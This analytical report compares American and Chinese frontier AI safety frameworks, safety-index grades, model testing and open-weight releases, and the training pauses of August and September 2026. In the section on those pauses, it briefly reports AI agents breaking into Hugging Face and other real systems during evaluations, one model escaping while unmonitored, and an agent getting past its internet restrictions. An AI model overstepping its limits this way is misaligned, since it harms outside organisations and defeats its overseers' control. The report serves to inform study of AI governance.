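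Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. An internal body must approve a written safety case before broad release, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*. An independent commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the April 2026 update as an improvement that still relies on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

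Meta defines its thresholds by outcome. Under the July 2025 version of its framework, Meta would withhold a model that gave significant help towards a catastrophic attack, and stop developing one that uniquely made such an attack possible. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares this version with the other American frameworks. After the July version, Meta added provisions on loss of control, in which AI systems escape human direction.

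In 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published the most detailed Chinese framework. It covers a wider range of dangers than most American frameworks, including self-replication and collusion between AI systems. Under the framework, developers should strengthen safeguards when a model crosses a "yellow line", which is an early warning, and suspend development or deployment when it crosses a "red line", which marks an intolerable risk. The laboratory tested American and Chinese models that year and found that none had crossed a red line. But the framework does not bind the companies that make China's leading models.

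| Framework | Dangers covered | Thresholds | Required response | Who decides or checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Four abilities | Its own planned safeguards; delay depends on competitors | Chief executive and safety officer; board and an independent trust if the case relies on rivals' risks; some outside review |
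| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | High and Critical | Safeguards before release, or during development | Internal advisory group, which leaders can overrule |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, misaligned AI and automated research | Critical capability levels | Tighter security and an approved safety case | Internal body |
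| Meta, updated by 2026 | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control | Outcomes, partly undisclosed | Withhold the model or stop development (2025 version) | Management |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, 2025 | Seven, from cyberattacks to collusion | Yellow and red lines | Restrict, then suspend | Nobody with power over other developers |

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu have not published safety frameworks of their own. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which the American testing organisation METR compiled before Anthropic rewrote its policy, lists 12 developers with published policies. The list includes companies from South Korea, Canada and the United Arab Emirates, but not Moonshot or any other Chinese developer.

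### Scores and what they measure

The broadest comparison of conduct is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published in July. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The table gives the overall scores and the grades in three of the areas.

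| Company | Country | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ | B− | B− |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | US-owned | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D+ | C− | D− |
| Zhipu | China | 0.88 | F | D− | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | D− | C− |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | D− | D | F |
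| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F |

Differences among American companies are larger than the difference between the two countries. The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, a gap of 1.04, while Anthropic scores 2.01 more than xAI. The gap between the countries accounts for about 43 percent of the variance in the eight scores, and differences within each country account for the other 57 percent. Nearly all of the variation within countries is among the American companies, since the Chinese scores are all within 0.41 of each other. Nationality still matters, because four of the five American companies score above every Chinese one.

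The gap also varies by area. On risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities and the use of outside testers, the American grades average about 1.8 and the Chinese companies all fail. On current harms, which covers safety benchmarks, user protection and actual incidents, the American average is about 1.5 and the Chinese average about 1.4. Chinese developers thus look much worse on what they test and disclose than on the harms outsiders can observe.

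The institute's method may explain part of that difference. It relied mainly on public documents and admits it cannot always tell poor transparency from poor practice. It gave its experts an explanation of Chinese regulation to reduce this bias. But a company can still score badly on two of the indicators without its models being any more dangerous. One is whether it answered the institute's own survey, which Zhipu did and Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. The other is whether it endorsed a 2025 statement against building superintelligence, which the institute had organised.

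The grades show no sign that Chinese developers are catching up. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Zhipu's and DeepSeek's grades fell, while those of Alibaba, Anthropic and Google DeepMind stayed the same. The institute added two indicators between the editions, on safety incidents and military use, so small changes in the grades mean little.

Testing the models directly avoids some of these problems. Concordia AI runs a platform that evaluates frontier models. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August it reported that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. These trends describe the frontier as a whole, so they do not show whether American and Chinese models are becoming equally risky.

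Government testers in both countries have also found weaknesses in Chinese models. In July 2025 the Chinese government institute CAICT tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT rated four as low risk or better and nine as medium risk, leaving two that did worse. Most of CAICT's published results do not name the models, so customers cannot use them to choose a safer one and developers have less reason to fear a bad score. In September 2025, American government testers found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on American models. The American testers had an interest in discouraging the use of Chinese models, but CAICT also found weaknesses in them.

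### Testing and open release

Chinese developers may test more than they disclose. In 2025 the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks', source says* reported that DeepSeek had tested its models internally for frontier risks. The report rests on one unnamed source, and outsiders cannot judge the tests because the results are secret. American companies publish far more, but their tests have gaps too. The Future of Life Institute found that no company had run trials on its flagship model to measure how much it helps people cause harm. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use".

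A developer that releases a model's weights can't take them back, and anyone who has downloaded them can train the safeguards away. A company that only sells access can still block a dangerous user or switch the model off. Chinese developers have released the weights of much stronger models than American developers have, so they seem to accept more risk of misuse, even if their best models are less capable than the best American ones.

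Zhipu's GLM-5.3 is the best case for comparison because Zhipu itself called the model dangerous. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that on 14 August 2026 Zhipu said it would delay the weights for two weeks because GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Zhipu used the time to test the model with vetted security partners and strengthen its safeguards. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying open weights.

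American developers treated their strongest hacking models more cautiously. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Zhipu's temporary restriction with lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register before using such models. Zhipu claimed that GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a leading cybersecurity benchmark, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). If that result reflects the models' real abilities, Zhipu accepted a much larger risk than Anthropic did. But in the simulated attack described earlier, another leading Chinese model, Kimi K3, was far less successful than the best American models.

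### The pauses of August and September 2026

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. Soon afterwards, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might be at the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both as reasons for strengthening safeguards throughout training. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused two weeks of reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for release and put its largest planned training run on hold. That run resumed on 28 August.

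The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI also made a new kind of monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, although this adds about 20 percent to the computing they need. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. In late September, after an agent in a training run got past its internet restrictions, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

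Anthropic found that its models had broken into real systems during evaluations. It halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, six months after dropping its promise to pause. Anthropic was therefore still willing to pause when something went wrong, even without a written pledge. These pauses are weaker evidence of foresight, because both companies acted only after their models had attacked outsiders.

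No Chinese developer has announced a similar pause in training. Zhipu's two-week delay affected only the release of one model's weights, and its later delay of GLM-5.5 concerned chips and defences against distillation. Chinese developers may be less cautious, or they may have had less reason to stop because their models were weaker and had caused no known accident of this kind. They also publish so little about their internal work that an unannounced pause could go unnoticed. A fair comparison would require a case in which a Chinese developer discovered that its own agents had broken out of a test.

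### Race pressure, copying and market position

The strongest evidence that race pressure lowers caution comes from the American frameworks. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some cite competitors as a reason. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time under terms that everyone can verify. This position resembles the strategy in the race models of starting safe and then matching the opponent, except that no company offered to go first.

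American and Chinese developers have become slightly more alike as a result, apparently without copying each other, because the Americans gave up a promise that the Chinese had never published. But the competitors that Anthropic worries about need not be Chinese, since its policy never mentions China and its closest rivals are American. The pledges may also have weakened because they were easy to make when dangerous models were years away. A company without rivals might also have regretted them once they threatened to delay a valuable product, though it could not have cited competition as its reason for dropping them.

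Safety practices have also spread by imitation, at least in companies' written commitments. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading AI companies made a set of safety commitments, and Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign. That December, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies adopted commitments of their own. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the two sets used similar language about testing for severe threats, disclosing what models can do and building internal safety organisations. Anthropic (2026) offers its own safety policy as an example for other companies.

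Chinese developers have copied safety rules less completely in substance. Zhipu and the other companies that signed in Seoul promised to publish a safety framework, but more than two years later Zhipu still has not. This fits well with Farrell's theory that armies copy most faithfully what outsiders can see, since a signature is more visible than an internal rule. Zhipu's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 is a better sign that practice is spreading too, because it came after Anthropic and OpenAI had restricted their own hacking models. However, any developer with a dangerous model and an approaching release date might think of such a delay without copying a rival. In October, Concordia AI reported that ByteDance had a new safety department and that Moonshot was curbing offensive cyber use of its Kimi models.

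Law explains some of the similarity among American frameworks and some of their difference from Chinese practice. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). A year later, its *Frontier Governance Framework* included harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI names the same four risks, and OpenAI says it wrote the framework to meet specific regulatory obligations. The same rules would push any company selling in Europe to cover these risks.

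Chinese developers answer mainly to Chinese regulators. The experts who graded Zhipu and Alibaba thought the companies' ratings largely reflected regulation rather than their own initiative, and one called leaving extreme risks entirely to the government "complete passivity". The US government also restricts American developers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security.

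Regime type alone can't explain the scores, because Mistral, a French company under the EU's strict rules, has the lowest of all, and xAI scores below two of the three Chinese companies. Like the Chinese developers, Mistral is a challenger that publishes model weights to win users and has less money for safety research than the leaders. One company is thin evidence, but it suggests that some of what looks like a Chinese attitude to risk is common among companies trying to catch up. Alibaba may soon provide a better test, because if it keeps Qwen4-Max closed, it will be able to restrict dangerous users as OpenAI and Anthropic do, while still operating under the same government.
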